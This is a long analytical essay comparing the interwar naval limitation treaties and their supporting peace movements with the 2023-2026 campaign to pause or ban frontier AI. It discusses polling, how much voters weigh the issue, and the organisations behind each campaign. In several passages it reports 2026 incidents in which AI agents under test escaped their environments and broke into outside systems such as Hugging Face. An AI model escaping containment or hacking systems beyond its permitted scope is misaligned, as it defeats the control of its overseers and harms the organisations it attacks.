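# Interwar naval disarmament movements as a model for public pressure toward AI restraint

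## Naval limitation between the wars and the campaign to slow AI

Between 1922 and 1936, treaties limited the size of the battle fleets of the five largest naval powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy). Contemporaries called this disarmament, but "naval limitation" is more accurate because the treaties capped the fleets without abolishing any of them. Large peace movements, ranging from strict pacifists to supporters of the League of Nations, pressed governments for these treaties and for much more than the treaties delivered. Since 2023, another movement has asked companies and governments to hold back frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a small number of companies build. Both movements asked competitors to stop racing. The naval campaigners' governments did sign treaties, though historians dispute how much the campaigners contributed to that.

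### The naval race and the Washington Conference

In 1916 the United States adopted a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which it was still building five years later. These two types were the capital ships, the largest warships afloat and the usual measure of a navy's strength. Japan answered with an ambitious programme of its own. Britain came out of the First World War with the world's largest navy and a weakened economy, and it planned four more very large ships modelled on the battlecruiser *Hood*.

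*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of naval arms control after the war, names a shared desire to save money as a principal reason the United States, Britain and Japan came to a conference. The navy was the largest item in both the Japanese and American postwar budgets. The United States could have afforded to keep spending, but Japan could not, and neither, really, could Britain. There was also a diplomatic deadline, because Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan was coming up for renewal, and the head of the British Admiralty hinted to Washington that limitation would be harder to get after that. President Warren Harding, newly in office, wanted an issue that would strengthen him within his own party, and Senator William Borah was already sponsoring a resolution for a conference. In Japan, the politician Ozaki Yukio campaigned for talks in the press and in parliament. Public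 opinion was therefore one of several causes from the start, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

On 12 November 1921, the opening day of the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, read out a list of ships to be destroyed, many of them by name. Most of those present had expected a day of formalities. His reasoning appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the Senate's printing of the day's addresses. Hughes argued that each building programme called forth another, so rules about how to compete would not help, and the powers had to stop competing altogether. This meant scrapping half-built ships and losing the money already spent on them. No power would do that alone, so all of them had to do it together and in proportion. Hughes proposed basing the proportions on each navy's existing strength, measured in tons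 of capital ships, including those under construction. He also asked for a naval holiday of at least ten years, in which nobody would build a new capital ship.

| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Tonnage given up | Fleet left after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 under construction | 15 | 845,740 | 18 ships, 500,650 tons |
| Britain | 4 planned *Hoods* | 19 | 583,375 | 22 ships, 604,450 tons |
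| Japan | 7 building or with material assembled | 10 | 448,928 | 10 ships, 299,700 tons |

Newspapers everywhere printed the total as 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four British *Hoods* (172,000 tons), which are missing from the ship count. Neither figure includes another eight Japanese ships, planned but not begun, that Japan was also to abandon.

The American offer was costly. The United States had spent more than $330 million on the fifteen unfinished ships, some of which were over 80 per cent complete. According to Fanning, the delegation's own naval experts had hoped to finish the programme and settle at 820,000 tons of capital ships, level with Britain, but Hughes offered to stop at about 500,000. The Sunday Oregonian (1921) carried an Associated Press report that the plan went further than the keenest advocates of disarmament had dared to hope. The same front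 page reported that women's organisations had bombarded the president, Congress and the delegates with resolutions for a definite programme, but were still surprised by the scale of Hughes's plan.

### What the treaty fixed, and how it ended

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. New Zealand's delegate told his government, in a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the treaty kept the main features of the American plan, with the changes needed to win everyone's consent. The best-known change came about because Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. To preserve the ratios, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* explain, the United States was allowed to finish two battleships it would otherwise have scrapped. Britain was allowed to build two new ones. Each power gave up older ships in exchange, and the long-run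 ceilings rose five per cent above Hughes's figures.

The official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), sets those ceilings at 525,000 tons of capital ships each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures form the 5:5:3 ratio the treaty is still known for. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no power could begin building one until ten years after Hughes's speech. The powers had six months to make the condemned ships unfit for war and eighteen to destroy them. Aircraft carriers had separate ceilings of 135,000 tons each for the two largest navies and 81,000 for Japan. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to build no new fortifications or bases on many of their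 Pacific islands.

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of smaller warships. Hughes had proposed limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but none survived the negotiations. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a government could build as many as its legislature would pay for. Hughes had never proposed a limit on naval aircraft, on the ground that anyone could easily adapt certain commercial aircraft to naval use.

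Later interwar negotiations were largely an attempt to close that gap. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits and failed to agree, although Fanning thinks the failure helped prepare for the next attempt, at London in 1930. There the same three powers put ceilings on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They also agreed to build no new capital ships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The World Disarmament Conference, which opened at Geneva in 1932, tried to limit armies and air forces as well as navies. Germany withdrew in October 1933, and the conference petered out in 1934 without an agreement.

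The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless one of the powers gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* dates the withdrawal to 1935 and attributes it to a younger, more militant group of naval officers who wanted a better ratio or outright parity. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, and the Washington and London limits on fleet size both expired at the end of 1936.

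### Four demands about AI

The naval campaigners argued about how far to go, but Hughes's plan gave them a single proposal to support. The AI campaign has several, and its supporters often call for more than one at once. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress to rein in the frontier laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. A fourth policy, a voluntary pause by the companies, also has advocates. The four policies differ in who has to act and what has to stop.

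**Safety rules** let development continue on conditions, such as tests before release, outside audits or a government licence, so a company can sincerely want them and still race its competitors. They are the mildest demand and the only one with much open support among industry leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some of these leaders were urging Congress to impose guardrails.

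**A pause by companies** needs no law. In February 2026, marchers in London called on the chief executives of the leading companies to support a pause publicly, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Executives who agreed could later change their minds, and nothing would bind a company that stayed out.

A pause by law would take the decision away from AI developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before the US Congress. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and forced dissolution for companies. Both measures would bind only those whom American law can reach.

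**A treaty banning superintelligence** is meant to deal with that limit. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements, but would not itself create one. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reports that around 150 people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters for a treaty between the United States and China. One of them, a former software engineer, argued much as Hughes had that if only one company slows down, its competitor will take the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China will take it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, had already proposed a draft agreement modelled on the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

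Even the definition of superintelligence varies between texts. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines it as AI vastly more capable than humans. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill sets a much lower bar, requiring only that a system match human performance across a broad range of tasks. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that the company's president said Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly the human level. The bill's ban might therefore cover a product already on sale, whereas a ban using Bloomberg's definition would cover only future systems.

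The 1922 Washington treaty most closely resembles the demand for a pause by treaty, though it matches none of the four demands exactly. It had a fixed term and capped the fleets each side already had. Its limit of 35,000 tons per ship resembles a safety rule because it allowed building within a specification. People asking for a superintelligence treaty want to forbid a class of weapon before anybody has built one, which the Washington treaty did not do. Anyone who cites it as a precedent should therefore specify for which demand.

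### From the 2023 letters to autumn 2026

The public campaign began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no specific demands, which no doubt made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

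The demand became stricter in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presented a statement against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". This ban could be lifted once those conditions are met, unlike the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill, and the statement does not specify who should enact it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

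The campaign could point to events from the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got onto the internet during testing and broke into other organisations' systems. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced his bill on 3 September, while the Associated Press reports that he unveiled it on the 23rd. The dates probably differ because, as NDTV noted, the full text was not yet out on the earlier one. Also on the 23rd, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. A day later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and added that the situation required practical solutions. The bill is unlikely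 to pass a Republican Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### The chain from opinion to policy

A movement can be large and right and still change nothing, because several conditions must be met before public opinion affects a government's decision. The first is *support*, which means that people favour restraint when asked. The second is *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with their other concerns. For example, a voter may want AI slowed but still choose a candidate based on food prices.

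Support that matters to people also needs *organisation*. Politicians mostly deal with constituencies, meaning organised parts of the public that can deliver votes, money, members or publicity. These groups choose *tactics*, from petitions to marches, and the tactics have to work through *a means of acting on government*, something officials need and the public can withhold. In the naval case the obvious means was public money for warships, which a legislature had to vote every year. The last link is *policy*, a binding rule or halt, and if the policy is a treaty, a foreign government also has to agree to it.

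The chain can break at any link, and a strong early link does not make up for a weak later one. A treaty does not prove that the chain worked, since governments may want restraint for their own reasons, as the finance ministries of 1921 plainly did. A politician who wanted to resist but felt unable to would count as evidence. A press cable of 14 November 1921, from a New Zealand newspaper and now in Papers Past's *Disarmament*, gives a hint of this. It reported that the US Senate and the Navy Department disliked some aspects of Hughes's plan, and that the Senate rather resented not having been consulted. But the correspondent's informant thought that nobody would dare to antagonise public opinion, which was showing signs of being roused as seldom before. This is one anonymous source, two days into the conference. It also suggests that influence ran in both directions, because Hughes's speech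 was part of what had roused the public.

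## Public support and how much the issue weighs with voters

American senators reportedly did not dare to antagonise public opinion in November 1921, but they had no way of measuring it. Pollsters began to survey national samples only in the mid-1930s, when the naval treaties were close to expiring. In 2026, at least eight organisations polled Americans about AI, so support for restraint is fairly easy to measure. Measuring how much the issue weighs with voters takes more care, because the result depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

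### Reading opinion without polls

Politicians in 1921 had no polls and judged public opinion from newspapers, letters and resolutions. Newspapers carried what editors and correspondents thought the public wanted, and the editors had no polls either. The letters came from people who cared enough to write, and the resolutions came from groups such as the women's organisations that pressed Harding, Congress and the delegates before Hughes spoke.

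The number of petitions, letters and resolutions sent to Washington cannot show what share of Americans favoured naval limitation. Suppose a federation of clubs with 100,000 members holds a convention, and 500 delegates vote for a resolution on disarmament. A clerk in Washington could record that as one message, 500 supporters or 100,000. Some members will also have signed a petition at church and written to their senator, so the clerk may count them three times. People who had no view on the fleet had little reason to write, so the total would leave most of them out.

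Mail carries some information that a poll lacks. Writing a letter or attending a meeting takes an evening, rather than the few seconds needed to answer a pollster, and people who make that effort are more likely to remember how their senator voted. A politician who wants to stay in office might reasonably worry more about 10,000 letter-writers than about a million people who mildly agree with them. A monthly jump in mail also means that more people are engaged or that somebody is organising them better. But the volume of mail doesn't separate how many people support a cause from how much they care about it. A senator in 1921 could not easily tell whether a full mailbag came from a small, passionate minority or reflected a general mood.

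### Why the fleets mattered to people

*Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (Tarbell, 1922) collects the weekly pieces that the American journalist Ida Tarbell wrote for a newspaper syndicate about the Washington conference. Before the conference met, she heard people all around her saying that it would end war. She thought they possibly believed it, because they wanted war to end so badly.

The most obvious reason for public support is the war. The conference opened one day after the third anniversary of the armistice, and millions of families in the participating countries had lost someone. Campaigners did not have to persuade anybody that a great war could happen, or explain what one was like. Tarbell recalled Lincoln's prediction that soldiers who returned to their farms after the Civil War would not take up arms again for fifty years. She noted that they did so after only thirty-three,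 but half-heartedly, and she thought the Great War had made people still fonder of home.

Grief over the war could have led people to demand a stronger League of Nations, a harsher peace with Germany, or a bigger navy. It led them to focus on battleships because they believed that armaments cause wars. Hughes held a careful version of this belief, in which each building programme prompted another. Many people went much further and thought that nations without arms could not fight, which Tarbell called a delusion. She argued that men with a quarrel would seize any old musket, as they had at Lexington, so the conference had to settle the quarrels in the Pacific as well as limit arms. The public hoped for so much that it alarmed the people who had called the conference, who had never meant to disarm anybody. But the belief did not have to be correct to make the issue weigh more with voters,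 because it gave people who hated war something definite to ask for.

Taxes were another reason to support disarmament. Tarbell's main complaint about the agenda was that it put limitation of armament first, which made the meeting look like a "glorified international committee on tax reduction". Still, she imagined the powers halving their military spending for five years, and listed what people could have instead: useful work, schools, bread, better shelter and time for play. She thought much of the resentment at spending on warships and naval bases would then disappear. She also described workers as bitterly resenting the idea of having to make weapons again. A voter with no interest in Japan or the League could still want lower taxes, so the cost of the fleet probably won support from people whom the peace movement would not have reached.

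Her account also shows signs of real public attention. Thousands of people were getting out maps to find Yap, a Pacific island in dispute among the powers, or to trace the Chinese Eastern Railway. She worried that they would form violent opinions on very little knowledge, but their effort to find these places suggests that they cared about the issue. She also met plenty of sophisticated people who expected nothing from the conference because, they said, nothing had come from the peace talks in Paris.

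This account comes from one writer, covers only Americans, and draws much of its material from conversations in her own circle. She hoped the conference would succeed but thought its keenest admirers naive, so she may have made them sound simpler than they were, though she had less reason to make up how many there were.

Tarbell did not expect the mood to last. Once a threat of war passes, she wrote, governments lose interest, and peace schemes are left to "a few tireless and little considered groups". She thought the great peace ventures had grown out of wars already fought rather than fear of future ones. If she was right, the AI campaign starts at a disadvantage, because the disaster its supporters want to prevent has not happened.

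### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. On the pace of AI development, 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the AP's own account in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor* gives the sample as 2,140 and reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast".

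The poll question measures opinion about the speed of AI development, and someone can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose every law that would slow it down. Press accounts do not always distinguish that opinion from support for slowing AI. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70 per cent of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", although the AP describes a question about pace, not about what anyone should do.

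AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and TRT Haber reports that 45 per cent did so for competing with China. Far more people therefore rated control highly than competition, which is relevant because Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain. However, AP-NORC did not make respondents choose between the two.

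CBS News and the polling company YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults a week earlier, from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. More wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Yet most also thought the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China.

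The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is large enough to give some of it up, or if China slows down too. Hughes faced the same difficulty in 1921 and proposed that all the navies stop together. Only about half of voters seem to like the idea of an international agreement, although the CBS answers might suggest wider support. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May and asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. Respondents favoured coordinating by 51 to 49, well inside the poll's margin of three points. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

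The same voters were much more united on domestic regulation. Fox News found that 40 per cent thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent thought it very urgent. Other pollsters got similar answers earlier in the year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65 per cent overall, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74 per cent said in March that the government was not doing enough, up from 69 per cent in April 2025.

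Polls that ask directly about a pause mostly come from organisations that want one. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The fieldwork may be sound, but an advocate decides what to ask and when, and a pause "until proven safe" is easier to accept than one with no defined end. It is also easier to accept than stopping altogether, so this result does not contradict the CBS one.

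Of the AI campaign's four demands, safety rules have large bipartisan support in surveys by pollsters with no stake in the matter. A pause seems to have majority support, though most of the evidence comes from its advocates. The treaty, the demand closest to what the naval movement won, has the least support. However, the Fox question was about coordination in general, and voters might feel differently about a particular agreement that also bound China.

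People who agree that somebody should regulate AI also disagree about who should do it, whereas in 1921 it was clear who was responsible for the size of the navy. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry itself, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes another poll, in which 63 per cent doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

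The partisan gap is less consistent than the AP-NORC split suggests. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. This five-point gap compares with 22 points in the AP-NORC poll in September. Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position over the summer, but the two polls asked different questions, so they are poor evidence of a trend. The Annenberg survey had already found a 24-point gap on regulation in early spring.

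Differences by age are even less consistent across polls. Pointer reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 70 per cent of people under 30 were worried about the pace, compared with 60 per cent of those 60 and over. In the May Fox News poll, however, 69 per cent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 per cent of those 65 and over. YouGov also found that adults under 45 were more content with the pace than older adults. These conflicting results may mean that opinions are not very settled yet.

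### How the wording moves the answer

A January 2025 poll shows how a question affects answers within a single sample. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,228 Americans from 19 to 21 January for the publication Transformer, which reported the results in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

One question offered a choice between banning the development of more powerful AI systems and having no regulation. Forty-eight per cent chose the ban, 18 per cent chose no regulation, and about a third chose neither. Transformer reported that the public would rather ban AI development than have no regulation. That describes the answer fairly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nearly half of Americans want a ban.

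Another question included the option of safety rules, under which companies would have to meet safety and security standards and get approval from a government board before releasing an advanced model. The rules were chosen by 73 per cent, while 7 per cent chose no regulation and 20 per cent were unsure. These figures add up to 100, so a ban was evidently not among the options.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 21 per cent of the sample must have chosen the ban in one and the safety rules in the other, because 48 and 73 add up to 121. That is more than two in five of the people who chose the ban. They may still prefer a ban to rules, since neither question offered both. But the 48 per cent cannot be read as the overall level of support for a ban, because it only shows how many people chose a ban over having no rules. A question with all three options would have measured that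 support more directly, and would probably have found less of it.

Answers also vary when poll questions mention China. In its December 2025 poll, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the potential risks of AI and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. That result suggests that the public is largely unmoved by the argument that restraint at home hands the advantage to a competitor abroad, but most people in the CBS poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. "Careful" is an attractive word, and voters can choose it without agreeing to fall behind. Neither poll measured how far behind China people would be willing to fall in exchange for safety, a trade-off that opponents of restraint would raise in a real campaign.

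The wording of a poll can turn support for safety rules into apparent support for a ban, but caution is still the more popular side in every version of the question. No pollster cited here has found a wording that makes most people want faster AI development for its own sake. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute had YouGov ask 1,001 people whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent preferred slowing it down and 8 per cent preferred speeding it up.

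### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Support this broad would worry politicians if they expected people to vote on the issue. Shortly before the November 2026 congressional elections, Pew asked registered voters how important each of sixteen issues was to their vote, and AI ranked eleventh (Pew Research Center, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

| Issue | Democratic supporters | Republican supporters | All voters |
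|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Future of democracy | 85% | 69% | 73% |
| Healthcare | 82% | 53% | 68% |
| Immigration | 53% | 72% | 59% |
| Gun policy | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| AI | 54% | 34% | 44% |
| Environment and climate | 66% | 15% | 41% |

*Share of registered voters who called each issue very important to their vote; a selection from the sixteen in the Pew Research Center survey.*

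AI came ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates and twelfth among supporters of Republican ones. For an issue that hardly featured in politics a few years ago, 44 per cent is a respectable figure. But Pew let people call all sixteen issues very important, and many evidently did so for a long list, whereas deciding how to vote is more like having to pick one.

Gallup comes closer to that. It asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and its July questionnaire in Gallup (2026) indicates that respondents get no list of answers to choose from. The table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate row for AI. The nearest category is the advancement of computers and technology, which 1 per cent of Americans named in October 2026.

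The gap between 44 per cent and 1 per cent is mostly due to method. Pew asked people directly whether AI mattered, while Gallup left them to raise it themselves. Gallup's figure probably understates the concern, because a person who is afraid of losing a job to AI might well answer "unemployment" or "the economy". The Los Angeles Times quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose first worry about AI was that self-driving lorries would take his work, and an interviewer could easily record such an answer under jobs. Even with a generous allowance for this, AI is far from the top of the list.

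The exit polls of November 2026 show the same pattern. Asked by CBS News (2026) to pick their most important issue from a list, voters ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second. Republican voters ranked the economy first and immigration second. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most of the about 80,000 voters in a separate AP survey named either the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country. CBS covered AI under emerging issues, noting that more voters thought it was harming society than helping it.

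The one large exception concerns data centres rather than AI models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent called them crucial to their vote for Congress and a further 33 per cent called them a major factor. It would be a mistake to count these voters as supporters of a pause. In an August 2026 survey, described by its researchers in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28 per cent of respondents gave environmental damage as a reason for opposing data centres, and only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

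Voters who wanted AI restraint would also have had trouble knowing which party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party on AI, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. The Los Angeles Times reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue. The Democrats went on to win Congress, but they cannot claim that the country chose them to slow AI down. Politicians have an opening, since neither party has a clear advantage on AI and a large majority of the public leans toward restraint, but so far few voters have punished anyone for not taking it.

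### Whether the summer's incidents moved opinion

The events of 2026 seemed as likely as any to push AI up voters' list of priorities. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Other break-ins that year reached government agencies' websites. In September, as Pointer recounts, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model over safety concerns and postponed its stock market listing.

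Opinion on the pace of AI was lopsided well before this. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has figures from February, and Fox and YouGov had asked comparable questions by the spring.

| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | early 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, adults | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
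| YouGov, adults | 9–11 May | 71% | not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC, adults, from the Los Angeles Times | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Only the AP-NORC poll came after the break-in, and its figure for "too fast" is in the middle of the range. The comparison is rough because Fox asked about the use of AI rather than its development, and Pew recorded 16 per cent as not sure, while AP-NORC's other answers account for almost all respondents. Without the unsure, Pew's 63 per cent would become 75, and opinion would appear to have softened after the incidents, which seems unlikely. The safest reading is that differences between the pollsters' questions affected the results more than the summer's events did. Those events might have raised support by a few points without these polls showing it.

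Americans had become warier of AI before July. The 2026 edition of an annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup 2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found 63 per cent of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Because so many people already favoured caution, the incidents could change few minds about whether AI was moving too fast, but could do far more to change how much people cared.

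Gallup's monthly question is the best test of whether the July attack on Hugging Face made the issue more salient, because its wording stays the same. Gallup recorded 1 per cent for its computers and technology category in April 2026, less than half a per cent from May to July, and 1 per cent from August to October. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and that it worked out only on the 20th that they were probably responsible. Gallup's July interviews ran from the 1st to the 19th, so the August reading is the first that could show a full reaction. It was higher than July's, but because the figures are rounded, the true increase might be a small fraction of a point, and it only returned the category to its April level. Gallup recorded no sharp rise in salience, which this question would have detected.

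The break-in had little in common with the war that lay behind the naval campaign. It killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of Hugging Face. It harmed only computer systems, so people had to imagine a worse event to be frightened by it, whereas people after 1918 could remember the war. Theusch, the truck driver, explained the danger of losing control of AI by describing a film, *The Terminator*, and said that there was nothing he could do about it.

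Politicians and executives seem to have reacted more than voters did. Pointer reports that by early October, industry leaders were calling for a slowdown and members of both parties had proposed laws. Most voters already agreed with them, but the coming election would be decided on the economy and the state of democracy. Congress was in recess for the election, and none of the proposals was likely to advance soon.

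## Who campaigned: churches, women's groups and unions then, safety groups, workers and residents now

At a conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told campaigners that she agreed with them about AI but needed more public support. This account comes from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising essay by da Rui and Fournes for the group that held the conference. A majority in the polls was of little use to her without people who would write to her and come to meetings, and such people usually reach a politician through an organisation.

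Interwar campaigners found most of their supporters inside existing organisations, such as churches, women's clubs and trade unions. AI campaigners started with almost nothing and founded their own groups, which are still tiny. In 2026 they also won endorsements from organisations with large memberships, though these often want something other than a pause.

### Borrowed members between the wars

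American women won the vote nationwide in August 1920, fifteen months before the Washington conference, and politicians could not yet be sure how women would use it. Senators therefore had some reason to be careful when a women's organisation told them that women wanted fewer battleships.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was among the most committed of these organisations. *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations in the 1920s* (LoCasto and Sklar, 1998) traces it to the Woman's Peace Party, which the reformer Jane Addams led from 1915, and to a congress of women at The Hague that year. Its founders had tried to end the First World War through mediation, so it had leaders, foreign contacts and a settled purpose well before anyone proposed a naval treaty. But its members were convinced pacifists, and it never became a mass organisation.

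Campaigners had to draw their numbers from clubs that women had joined for other reasons. The National Council of Women, a federation of such clubs, passed resolutions at its biennial session, dated the day before Hughes read out his list of ships. The Jane Addams Papers Project's *Washington Naval Conference (1921-1922)* lists them among the papers that mention the conference, along with speeches to a college club and to the girls' club of a high school near Chicago. Each of these clubs already had a meeting place and an audience. Campaigners also formed new bodies in 1921, including a Women's Committee for World Disarmament, but a committee a few months old had little to offer a politician without the members of older clubs.

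Organised labour could offer far more people. Samuel Gompers led the American Federation of Labor, whose unions had several million members. The Jane Addams Papers Project lists a letter from him to a Central Labor Union in September 1921, and another to Addams a week later. Unions had dues, halls and voters in industrial districts. In principle they could also strike, which women's clubs and churches could not threaten to do. A strike against the fleet would have been awkward, because the workers best placed to hold one were in shipyards and steel mills, where their wages depended on building battleships.

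The Federal Council of Churches, a federation of American Protestant denominations, could give the campaign access to pulpits. A minister who preached on disarmament reached people who would never have gone to a peace meeting, and he reached them every week at no extra cost. But a denomination's membership was a poor measure of support for naval limitation, because people came to church to worship and many of them presumably had no opinion on the size of navies.

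Britain's League of Nations Union is the clearest example of this borrowing. Yearwood (2012), reviewing Helen McCarthy's history of the Union, puts its membership at more than 400,000 at its 1931 peak. Its journal, *Headway*, had a peak circulation of about 100,000. The Union drew heavily on church and chapel congregations, in which women were the majority. It appealed most to Nonconformists, Protestants outside the Church of England, and hardly at all to Roman Catholics. Nonconformists had also been a mainstay of the Liberal Party, and many Liberals turned to the Union as their party broke up. The Union's speakers got into classrooms easily, but teachers' worries about propaganda limited how much they could campaign there.

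Middle-class branch officers and very rich patrons dominated the Union, although it was supposed to be for everybody. It recruited trade unionists and had socialists among its leaders, but workers who joined often felt that other members talked down to them. One trade unionist who went with a deputation to Downing Street called his colleagues "a poor babbling crowd" and said he felt out of place.

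Members who came through a chapel may not care much about the cause. A branch secretary later admitted that very few members, even the devoted ones, had found the League's founding Covenant absorbing. In the later 1920s the Union pressed the government to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the international court, but gave up when ministers would not agree. Still, its size earned it respect, and according to Yearwood even Neville Chamberlain was not ready to break with it openly in the late 1930s.

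The Union reached its peak of 400,000 members nine years after the Washington treaty and one year after the London treaty. Its peak membership therefore cannot explain the Washington treaty, which scrapped the most ships.

### Small groups with a single purpose

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set up an online chat server for people who wanted to halt advanced AI development. Da Rui and Fournes report that it has since set up groups in more than 15 countries and attracted thousands of supporters and volunteers. It did this on about $600,000. Judging by the job advertisements described in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), that is a year and a half of one entry-level salary at the AI company Anthropic. Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and was asking for donations, so he had reason to stress the group's achievements and its lack of money. PauseAI US is a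 separate organisation with its own leaders.

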